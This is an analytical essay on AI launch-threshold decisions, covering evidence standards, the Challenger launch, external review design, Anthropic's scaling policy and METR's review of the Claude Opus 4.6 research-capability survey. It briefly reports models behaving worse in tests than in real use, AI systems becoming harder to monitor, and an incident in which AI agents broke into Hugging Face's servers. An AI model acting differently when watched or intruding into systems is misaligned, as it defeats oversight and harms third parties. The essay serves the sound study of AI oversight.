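Judging passes and failures by different standards weakens the evidence, even if nobody lies or misreads a result. Suppose the staff accept any pass but repeat a failed test once, because a single failure may be a fluke. An unsafe model's chance of passing rises from 10% to 19% and a safe model's rises from 90% to 99%, so the likelihood ratio for a pass drops from 9 to about 5. If the staff had a plausible reason to set aside up to eight failures in a row, an unsafe model would pass 61% of the time, about the rate assumed earlier for staff under pressure.

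The two staff biologists in the memo found the model little help after an afternoon. If they had been impressed, the staff might well have objected that two people prove nothing, that an afternoon is too short, and that biologists are not novices. All three objections also apply to the actual result. The last is stronger there, because experts need less help than novices and so may find even a dangerous model unhelpful.

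The check concerns the method and doesn't require a result to count equally in both directions. Suppose the biologists have a 40% chance, in one afternoon, of noticing that a dangerous model is a great help, and a 2% chance of wrongly thinking so about a safe one. Finding the model a great help would then favour danger by a ratio of 0.40/0.02, or 20, while not finding it so would favour safety by a ratio of only 0.98/0.60, or about 1.6. The results differ in strength because one successful demonstration can establish that a model is able to do something, whereas a failure may only mean that the two biologists asked the wrong questions.

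The check also doesn't require the company to demand as much evidence for holding back as for releasing. If a mistaken override does 50 times as much harm as needless restraint, the company should hold back on fairly weak evidence and release only on strong evidence. But it must look for flaws in a method whether or not it likes the result.

The staff can't answer this question by introspection, but the company can decide whether a method is good enough before anyone sees the result. If the result is already known, the company can give some assessors the real report and others a copy with the results reversed, and ask both groups to list the method's faults. This is close to what Uhlmann and Cohen did when they swapped the police chief candidates' qualifications. If the assessors with the unwelcome version find more faults, the company should consider those faults when reading the real report.

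### Challenger and the burden of proof

A decision can also change without any change in the evidence if the people involved shift the burden of proof. This happened the night before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. A seal in one of the booster rockets failed, and the shuttle broke apart about a minute after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, led by William Rogers, reconstructed the decision in its report later that year.

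Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned on the afternoon of 27 January that the temperature might fall to 18°F overnight. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the company's engineers feared that cold, hardened rubber would seal too slowly. On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F a year earlier, hot gas had leaked past the main O-rings. In a teleconference that evening, the engineers recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F.

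The NASA managers in charge of the boosters did not accept this. One of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. When pressed for figures, the engineer Roger Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify his concern, though he had been trying to get the data since October.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague went on arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision. When the call resumed, Thiokol told NASA that the data were inconclusive and recommended launching.

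Lund later told the Commission that his company had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and the company couldn't. He realised only days later that the roles had switched. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could never have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them didn't.

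The Commission found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. It also wrote that NASA appeared to be making a contractor prove that a launch was unsafe, but that contractor was Rockwell, and its concern was ice on the launch pad, which did not cause the accident.

Inconclusive evidence has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it barely changes anyone's estimate of the risk. When the data are inconclusive, the shuttle stays on the ground if the people who want to launch have to prove their case, but it flies if the burden of proof shifts to the people who want to wait. The developer's staff would be shifting the burden in the same way if they argued that, because the pathogen score is unreliable, nobody has shown the model to be dangerous.

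Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project's manager, objected that Thiokol was in effect proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. The objection sounds reasonable, but pressure to launch can't easily explain why Thiokol argued against launching. NASA also hadn't been strict about its existing rules. It had placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985 because of damage to the seals, and Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved the Challenger launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

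The managers also do not seem to have treated the evidence even-handedly. They pressed the engineers for figures, while Mulloy supported launching by citing two tests in which a seal had worked at 30°F, although neither test had used a real joint.

NASA would have been wrong to reverse the burden of proof even if Challenger had landed safely. Knowing how the flight ended makes it easy to judge the people involved harshly, but Lund and Mason remembered their final discussion as calm and rational, and the link between cold and damage was open to dispute.

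### What invented numbers can show

Nobody knows what share of models above a threshold are unsafe, or how often a developer's staff would clear an unsafe one. A critic could fairly object that the formula makes guesses look like measurements, and that a team eager to launch will pick the guesses that let it. If the staff put the initial chance of danger at 5% and the cost ratio at 20, the required likelihood ratio drops to about 1.05, and their own opinion is enough to justify the release.

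The rate at which unsafe models pass, which is the number that matters most, may also be getting harder to estimate. Evidence of safety is weaker when models recognise tests, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A developer can't correct for recognition by taking a fixed amount off every score, because its effect varies. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the description was true and in the other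 when it was false.

But some of the conclusions don't depend on the guesses. Whatever the initial chance of danger, a finding that would have been the same with or without the danger doesn't change that chance, and passing a test is weaker evidence if the developer could have tried again after failing.

One can also work backwards from the decision to what someone would have to believe to defend it. In the original example, the staff's opinion would justify a release by itself if the initial chance of danger were no more than about 3%, if a mistaken override were less than four times as bad as needless restraint, or if the staff cleared fewer than about one unsafe model in twenty. Anyone who wants to launch on that opinion has to defend one of these claims, or a milder combination of them. That is much harder than writing in a memo that the evidence shows the model to be safe, because it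 could mean telling a board that helping somebody build a weapon would be only four times as bad as launching a month late.

A company can make the guesses harder to skew by setting them before it tests the model and by having people outside the launch team choose them. It can use a range where it doesn't trust a single figure. If waiting is better across the whole range, it doesn't need the exact number. If the answer changes within the range, the company knows which number to investigate.

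It can even measure some of them. Airports test their screeners by sending people through with dummy weapons. A developer could similarly train a few models to be good at a harmless but difficult laboratory task, mix them in with ordinary models, and count how many its reviewers wrongly clear. Reviewers may be more careful in a drill than before a real launch, so the test would probably underestimate how often they make this mistake, but it would be better than a guess.

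No experiment can measure the cost ratio, because it depends on how much a delay matters compared with harm to other people. The company bears most of the losses from a delay and very little of the harm from an attack, so it has an incentive to set the ratio too low.

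## Third test: review by someone without a stake

An outsider who neither gains nor loses from the launch has no such incentive, so the developer could ask one to review the staff's case. Even then, the review helps only if the outsider catches mistakes the staff missed, and she can do that only if she isn't prone to the same errors.

A less accurate reviewer can therefore catch more of the staff's mistakes. In the earlier example, the staff wrongly cleared 180 of 300 unsafe models. Suppose a former member of the team, who uses the same methods, would clear only 165 of the 300, all of which the staff also cleared. She is more accurate than the staff, but her review would stop only 15 of the unsafe models they cleared. An outside biologist would clear 210 of the 300, which is worse than the staff, but his mistakes are independent of theirs. He would clear 70% of the 180 models they wrongly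 cleared, or 126, so his review would stop 54.

A former colleague may own no shares in the company and still make the same errors as the staff, because she learned the job from them. A reviewer may also repeat their errors if she sees only the evidence they selected or hopes they will hire her again.

### Five choices in setting up a review

A company has to decide who appoints and pays the reviewer, what she can see, whether she reports before the decision, whether her verdict is binding, and who can stop her from publishing it.

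Some of the best evidence on payment comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan 2013). Each plant usually chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the reform changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from payment alone.

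A reviewer who sees only the staff's memo can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, but not whether the staff ran five tests and reported one. To check that, she needs to see every result, including the low scores that nobody disputed, and to question the people who did the work. In reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In an earlier pilot, METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions its assessment would depend on.

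Review before a decision is much more useful than review afterwards, when customers already use the model and a critical finding means asking executives to admit a mistake. Even a review just before release may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before its public release. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to offer embedded evaluation, but the point about timing still holds.

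A binding verdict prevents a team with compromised judgment from overruling the reviewer, but it also prevents a team that is right from doing so. In the earlier example, the outside reviewers wrongly held back 70 of the 700 safe models. One compromise is to keep the threshold in force until the reviewer answers, and then let the board reject her verdict if it publishes its reasons. The company keeps the final decision, but ignoring her becomes harder.

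Companies sometimes try to suppress unfavourable findings. In 1999, a trial of Remune, an experimental HIV treatment, ended early after its monitoring board found little prospect that the trial would show a benefit. The manufacturer wanted the published article to include its own, more favourable analysis. When the investigators published without it, the company demanded millions of dollars in damages.

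An AI developer has a better reason than that for wanting some control, because a full account of a pathogen test could help someone who wants to do harm. The developer could have the right to remove dangerous details, while the reviewer keeps the right to publish her conclusion and to say whether the missing material affected it. METR worked on roughly these terms when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. Readers learn what METR thinks and that they can't check most of its grounds, which is better than not knowing that anything is missing.

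### How much freedom to allow without a check

Economists have studied a simpler version of the developer's problem. In "Commitment vs. Flexibility" (2006), Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos imagine a saver who expects to learn later how badly she needs money, and to be tempted to overspend. Planning ahead, she values spending *c* and saving *k* at θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*), where *U* and *W* are the benefits of spending and saving and θ is the strength of her need. When the time comes, she values them at θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*), with β below 1, so she gives saving less weight than she intended. Only she can observe θ.

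The best arrangement always sets a minimum level of saving, and so a limit on spending. If her needs vary in a certain way, this limit should be the only rule, leaving her free to spend whatever she likes below it. The limit should equal the spending she would have chosen in advance for the average of the cases in which it will stop her. If she expects a strong enough temptation, the limit leaves her no freedom.

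In "Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification", Marina Halac and Pierre Yared (2020) add someone who can learn θ at a cost. If the cost is low enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The party acts freely below the limit, but to go above it must ask for a check, and then gets what the facts justify. If checking is expensive, the best rule may require a check only for intermediate requests.

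To illustrate what the check adds, suppose a household's real need in any month is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and temptation always makes it want to spend $200 more than it needs. Suppose also that the loss from spending the wrong amount is the square of the error, and that each check causes the same loss as a $100 error.

| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always spend exactly $500 | 83,333 |
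| Spend anything | 40,000 |
| Spend anything up to $800 | 29,333 |
| Spend anything up to $100, and more after a check | 9,333 |

Rigid commitment does worst here, even worse than giving in to temptation every month. The check also makes a much stricter limit worthwhile, because the limit no longer stops the household from meeting a real need. Likewise, a developer with a trustworthy reviewer could set its threshold lower than it otherwise would.

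Much of this doesn't apply to AI. The saver knows her real need and is tempted to exaggerate it, whereas the developer's staff don't know whether their model is dangerous. In the economic models, whoever writes the rule knows how strong the temptation will be and how needs vary, but nobody has such figures for launches. Halac and Yared's check always reveals the truth, while a real reviewer misses some dangerous AI models. The tempted party in the economic models also can't choose the checker or rewrite the rule, but an AI company can usually do both. I would not use these economic models to calculate a threshold, but they do support the general design of the careful escape clause, which leaves ordinary decisions to the staff and requires a check for anything beyond the limit.

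### Trial monitors who see what the sponsor cannot

Medicine has used a version of this check for decades. In many large clinical trials, a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians reviews the results while the trial is running. The drug company sponsoring the trial and the investigators don't see which treatment is doing better. A separate statistician prepares the figures, and the committee applies stopping boundaries agreed in advance before recommending whether to continue, change or end the trial. The sponsor usually appoints and pays the members, and it makes the final decision. But the members receive fees that don't depend on the outcome, and they see the evidence before anyone with a stake in it.

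A dispute over AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine shows how this arrangement can work. On 22 March 2021, the company announced that the vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic disease in a large trial, conducted mostly in the United States. The trial's monitoring board, which had seen more recent data, wrote to the company and the government agencies involved that the announcement relied on outdated information. It suggested a figure between 69% and 74%. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the board's concern public that night. Within days, the company reported 76%, using newer data.

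The difference was small, and the final figure lay between the company's and the board's. The example doesn't depend on AstraZeneca having meant to mislead anyone. The board had no power to overrule the company, but it could correct the announcement because it already held the data and a public agency with no vaccine to sell was willing to publish the board's objection.

The developer could copy much of this by sending test results to the reviewers before the launch team, but the committee's clear measure of success would be harder to copy. Trial monitors mostly count things like infections and deaths, whereas the reviewers of a pathogen test have to judge whether the answers would help someone build a weapon.

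### Physicists who hide the answer from themselves

Physicists can keep a desired result from influencing their analysis even without an outside reviewer. In a blind analysis, they hide the result, or shift it by an unknown amount, until they have decided how to process the data. The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter (2015) urged other sciences to adopt the practice.

The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab measured how muons, heavier relatives of the electron, wobble in a magnetic field. The result depended on the frequency of a clock. Two Fermilab physicists from outside the experiment set the clock slightly off its normal frequency and kept the true value secret. The team could check its work, compare separate analyses and argue about corrections, but it could not tell whether a correction moved the result towards the theoretical prediction or away from it. In February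 2021, after agreeing that the analysis was finished, the team opened the envelopes containing the true frequency and learned the result.

The developer's staff already know the model's pathogen score, so the company could have outside biologists review the test without telling them the score or which questions the model got right. The biologists would identify the questions that a textbook answers and set a pass mark for the rest. The company would then remove the textbook questions and rescore the model. If the model still scores above the pass mark, the textbook argument fails. In the laboratory trial, the people who grade the novices' work shouldn't know which novices had the model's help.

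Blinding protects only against choices people make because they like the result. If everyone agrees in advance on a test that measures the wrong skill, the blinded answer will be wrong too. Blinding also works only once, because after people have seen the result, anyone who makes a further correction can be suspected of doing so because they dislike it.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describing the dangers of its models and why it thinks going ahead is justified. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July and was still the newest version listed on Anthropic's policy page after the page was updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

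The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report when the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. The "highly capable" threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Separately, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, can request a review, a power that Anthropic (2026) added in April.

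Neither condition concerns biology, so under these rules a developer could set aside its finding on a pathogen test without outside review unless the trust asked for one. Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model is highly capable, which gives it a large say in whether the review meant to check it happens. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, made a similar complaint about the February version, calling the conditions narrow and saying that Anthropic would effectively be "grading its own homework". The trust has since gained the power to ask for reviews, which answers part of the complaint.

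How close the company is to the trigger is disputed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) says the *Financial Times* reported later in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

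The conflict-of-interest rules are fairly strict. The reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the work and everyone above them must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Those individuals and their superiors also may not be related to, living with or romantically involved with anybody at the company. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The rule on income is looser. Anthropic says reviewers shouldn't depend "entirely" on it and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success, which leaves room for a firm that gets most of its income from them.

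The timing is weaker still, because outside reviewers' comments can arrive more than a month after the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the Risk Report and make the "ultimate determination" about whether it is adequate and what to develop or release. They then send it to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, but the two executives would already have approved it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the trust must approve it too, but the outside reviewer's verdict is never binding.

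Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including about how Anthropic behaved during the review. They also judge whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable.

Anthropic has since gone further than its policy requires. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. This deals with much of the timing problem, since people inside the company can raise a concern before a decision, but the arrangement remains voluntary.

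### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe how they use outside assessors and, when they release a new model, disclose how far those assessors were involved, but they don't have to use any. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. They conclude that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for assessment.

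The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires more. For models that pose a systemic risk, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model before release, in addition to their own testing. A company can skip this step only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

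| | Anthropic's policy | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When must outsiders be involved?** | When a highly capable model has a heavily redacted report, or the trust asks | Never, but the company must disclose their role | Before release, with two exceptions |
| **What do they examine?** | The company's argument | Whatever the company chooses | The model |
| **Who decides on release?** | The company | The company | The company |

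An evaluator who tests a model may never see the argument for setting a threshold aside. If the staff decide that the pathogen questions are too easy, the EU code usefully provides for someone else to test the model again, but it doesn't clearly provide for anyone to ask whether the staff would have noticed the fault if the score had been lower.

### Whether staff can talk to the reviewer

A reviewer often learns of a missing test only because an employee mentions it. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute relevant to this problem. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

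OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why the three were fired. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development hub. Korbak said the company blamed the way he communicated with METR and gave him no further details, and that talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

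Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint about confidentiality. But the researchers fear that the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety, and that could happen even if OpenAI is right. Employees who don't know what they're allowed to share will probably tell the next evaluator less.

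The law gives such an employee limited protection. SB 53 covers staff who work on serious safety risks when they report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not when they report it to a private evaluator like METR. A developer could fill this gap by agreeing in writing with the reviewer, before any dispute, on which subjects staff may discuss freely and which need permission. The developer would also let the reviewer report any refusal.

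### Capture, shared assumptions, scarce experts and delay

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

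METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic about the early warning threshold is some evidence against capture, though it agreed on the more important question of whether the risk was low. METR also raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which should make it easier to walk away from any one developer, although donors can have stakes as well. Neither point answers the objection about revocable access. A fixed-term contract would help, and a legal requirement would help more. Anthropic's chief executive proposed such a requirement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which includes auditing and embedded evaluators among its principles for a new law.

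A reviewer with no ties to the company may still share its assumptions. People who test AI models read the same papers and use similar methods, which may be poor. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and worries about relying on judgments that others can't inspect. If all the reviewers use the same bad test, they will agree on a wrong answer. The developer can reduce this risk by choosing people with different training, such as laboratory biologists for the pathogen questions, and by publishing enough evidence for outsiders to challenge the conclusions. It can't remove the risk, so it should give unanimous reviews less weight than it would in a field with better methods.

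Few people can do this work, so the EU code excuses a company that can't find anyone. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity, but acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The investment may produce more evaluators who depend on developers for their income. AI could do some of the work, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already includes a review by Claude of one of the company's risk assessments. Claude may well find errors cheaply, but a model that the company trained is a poor substitute for an outsider. It helps more to keep the reviewer's task small. The developer only needs someone who can find out whether a textbook answers the pathogen questions, not someone who can assess every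 danger of its model.

The launch is five weeks away, so if the staff send their memo today, a 30-day review would leave the board five days to read the answer. Reviews can run much longer. METR's review of the August 2026 Risk Report appeared on 5 November. A developer can save time by choosing its reviewers when it writes the policy and by giving them the test results as they come in. It can also release the model with the promised safeguards while the review continues. If none of that is quick enough, the developer has to wait for the review.

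## Applying the tests: Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold

A company doesn't need to set its threshold aside if it can find that the model never reached it. Anthropic made such a finding in February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. The threshold concerned research ability rather than pathogens, but Anthropic's situation resembled that of the imagined developer. The model had scored above limits Anthropic had set for its tests, and the company concluded that those tests were no longer enough to determine whether the model had reached the threshold.

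### What the policy required

Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, then in force, included a capability threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. To find Opus 4.6 below this threshold, Anthropic needed "strong evidence" that the model lacked the necessary skills. Without that evidence, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

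Crossing the threshold would not have stopped the launch. The policy required a certain level of protection against theft, which Opus 4.6 already had. It also required a written case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and explained how the company had reduced them. Anthropic calls this a sabotage risk report. When it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it promised to write one for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February, shortly after the launch.

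Anthropic therefore had less reason than the imagined developer to want a particular answer. Announcing that a model could replace the company's junior researchers would have attracted attention, but it would have added little to the work Anthropic had already promised to do.

### From automated tests to a survey of staff

Anthropic used its automated tests to show when a model was below the threshold, by setting limits under which a model surely couldn't do an entry-level researcher's job. On one set of research tasks the limit was 0.6. Opus 4.5 had scored 0.604, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. On another test, Opus 4.6 used an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) to make a piece of code run 427 times as fast. Anthropic equated a 300-fold improvement with 40 hours of an expert's work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the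 model had saturated most of these tests, so its scores were too high to help rule the threshold out.

The scores didn't establish that the model had crossed the threshold either. The tasks were short and well defined, while a researcher has to manage vague projects for weeks. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its technical staff whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their own field. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

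Several of those last five had given other answers that didn't fit. For example, some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. It gives the final result as 0 out of 16.

In the system card, Anthropic is candid about how weak its case was. It lists the five original survey answers, calls the case "more tenuous than for any previous model", and places Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" where its distance from the threshold was unclear. The survey summary in the Risk Report, published later in February, leaves out those answers and reports only that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

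### What METR found

According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one significant problem with the survey was that the lowest answer available to staff was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen this answer, and Anthropic could have truthfully reported a result of 0 out of 16.

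In the company's defence, the policy's test is whether a model is "unlikely" to reach a threshold. But the same passage requires strong evidence, and a 40% chance falls far short of that standard. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic named ASL-4, the safety level it hoped to rule out, in the title, and told staff in the opening that their answers would be a main input to that decision. It put the crucial question under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR didn't object to Anthropic telling staff what the survey was for, and it rated the framing, the small sample and the follow-ups as minor issues. It was concerned about the follow-ups because people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation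 than on a form. METR was more worried about whether staff can judge such things at all. Its own randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers had made it sceptical of people's reports of how AI affects their work.

Anthropic also told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, explaining that this person "was clearly answering something different". Even if so, we don't know what the person would have said about the actual threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) treated it as a significant issue that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no". It proposed saying instead that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups. METR dropped the issue from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

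Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI could greatly speed up research without completely replacing anyone, for example by running every experiment while people choose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons research, without arguing that automation would reach AI research first. METR thought it probably would, but wanted to see the argument.

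METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report. It relied heavily on its own tests of Opus 4.6, and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of science.

METR's review also had limits. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, though it found no reason in them to suspect that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anybody. Anthropic could also veto publication, because the two organisations were still piloting the process. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, and METR published a verdict that the company is unlikely to have welcomed. Still, a reader can't tell whether the possibility of a veto made METR more lenient in deciding which issues were minor. METR says it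 wants future agreements to let a company redact sensitive details but not block a review.

### What happens when only some people are asked again

Following up with only some of the staff can distort a survey even if nobody applies any pressure. Suppose that anyone who is asked a second time has a 20% chance of switching between a high answer ("likely" or "already possible") and a low one, because they were unsure or had misread the question. The expected results are:

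| Whom Anthropic asks again | High answers that stay high | Low answers that become high | Total high answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Only the five | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All 16 | 4 | 2.2 | 6.2 |

In this example, asking everyone again would raise the total because there are more low answers to switch, but asking only the five can never raise it, however fair the conversations are.

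But ordinary wavering doesn't explain what happened. If each person had a 20% chance of switching, the chance that all four who gave a direct answer would switch is 1 in 625. Each would have needed about an 84% chance of switching for all four to switch half the time. Something much stronger must have moved them. It could have been a wish to please the colleague who messaged them, or the explanation Anthropic reports, that they had misunderstood the question.

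If they had misunderstood it, Anthropic had a better reason for contacting only the five than the table suggests. Someone who imagined an easier job than the real one, and still thought the model unlikely to do it, would presumably say the same about the real one. So this mistake could make answers too high but not too low. But Anthropic also mentions "different" thresholds and second thoughts, which could have affected the other eleven too. For example, one of them might have judged the model as it was that day and forgotten about the three months of improvements.

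Staff estimates of the productivity gain from the model ranged from 30% to 700%. If anyone near the top of that range also answered "unlikely", those answers would deserve a follow-up as much as the combinations that puzzled Anthropic. The company could have passed the symmetry check by contacting all 16, or by deciding beforehand which combinations of answers would lead to a follow-up.

### Had Anthropic stated its reasons in advance?

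Anthropic's handling of the automated evaluations does fairly well on the first test. The *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 said that a score above 0.6 on the research tasks "would require closer scrutiny", not that it would prove a model had crossed the threshold. It also warned that later assessments might depend more on expert judgment. When Opus 4.6 scored above 0.6 and Anthropic turned to its staff's opinions, the company was following a course it had already described.

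Anthropic did less well on the survey. For Opus 4.5, it had questioned 18 people, most of them among the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool, after each had spent over two hours assessing the model. To rule out that the model had reached the threshold, Anthropic had required that fewer than half of the participants believe it could replace a junior researcher, and that their median estimate of its boost to productivity be below threefold.

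For Opus 4.6, the company surveyed a broader group and set no such standard. It said only that it would expect many of the staff to answer yes if a model had crossed the threshold. It explained the new sample by saying that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but admitted that lighter users may not know what a model can do.

Opus 4.6 would have met the November standard without any follow-ups. Five of the 16 answers (31%) were high, and the median estimate was a 100% gain in productivity, so Anthropic could have reported those five answers unchanged and kept its conclusion. But the November standard was lenient. If nearly a third of a company's surveyed staff think a model could soon do a junior colleague's job, the company doesn't have strong evidence that the model can't. A stricter standard, such as at most one high answer, would have obliged Anthropic either to treat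 the model as over the threshold or to explain publicly why the answers were wrong.

Anthropic also changed a biology standard at the same time. In one trial, experts use a model to help them write a protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders count the critical errors. Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 errors out of a possible 18 as an important warning sign for Opus 4.5, but lowered the figure to 1.8 for Opus 4.6. A model now has to be considerably more helpful to set off the warning.

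Anthropic had a good defense of this change, though it sounds like the kind that the first test should catch. The company had said in November that the old figure was very cautious and might be revised. The experts who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the model was clear of both figures and the change did not affect its release. The change could affect a later model's release, and Anthropic will be in a stronger position then for having made it when no release depended on it.

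### Was the evidence strong enough?

The answer depends largely on how one interprets the follow-ups. Suppose, using invented figures, that each member of staff had a 50% chance of giving a high answer if the model had crossed the threshold and a 15% chance if it had not. Five high answers out of 16 would then be about 1.2 times as likely if the model had crossed, which is almost no evidence either way. Zero high answers out of 16 would be about 4,900 times as likely if the model had not crossed.

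The second figure is much too large, because colleagues discuss the model with one another and so their opinions aren't independent. But the comparison suggests that nearly all the apparent strength of the survey came from a few private conversations, which even METR knew only from summaries.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence regarding the consequences of a mistake. Opus 4.6 already had the required security and the sabotage report was on its way, so a mistaken finding would have changed little about how the company handled the model in February.

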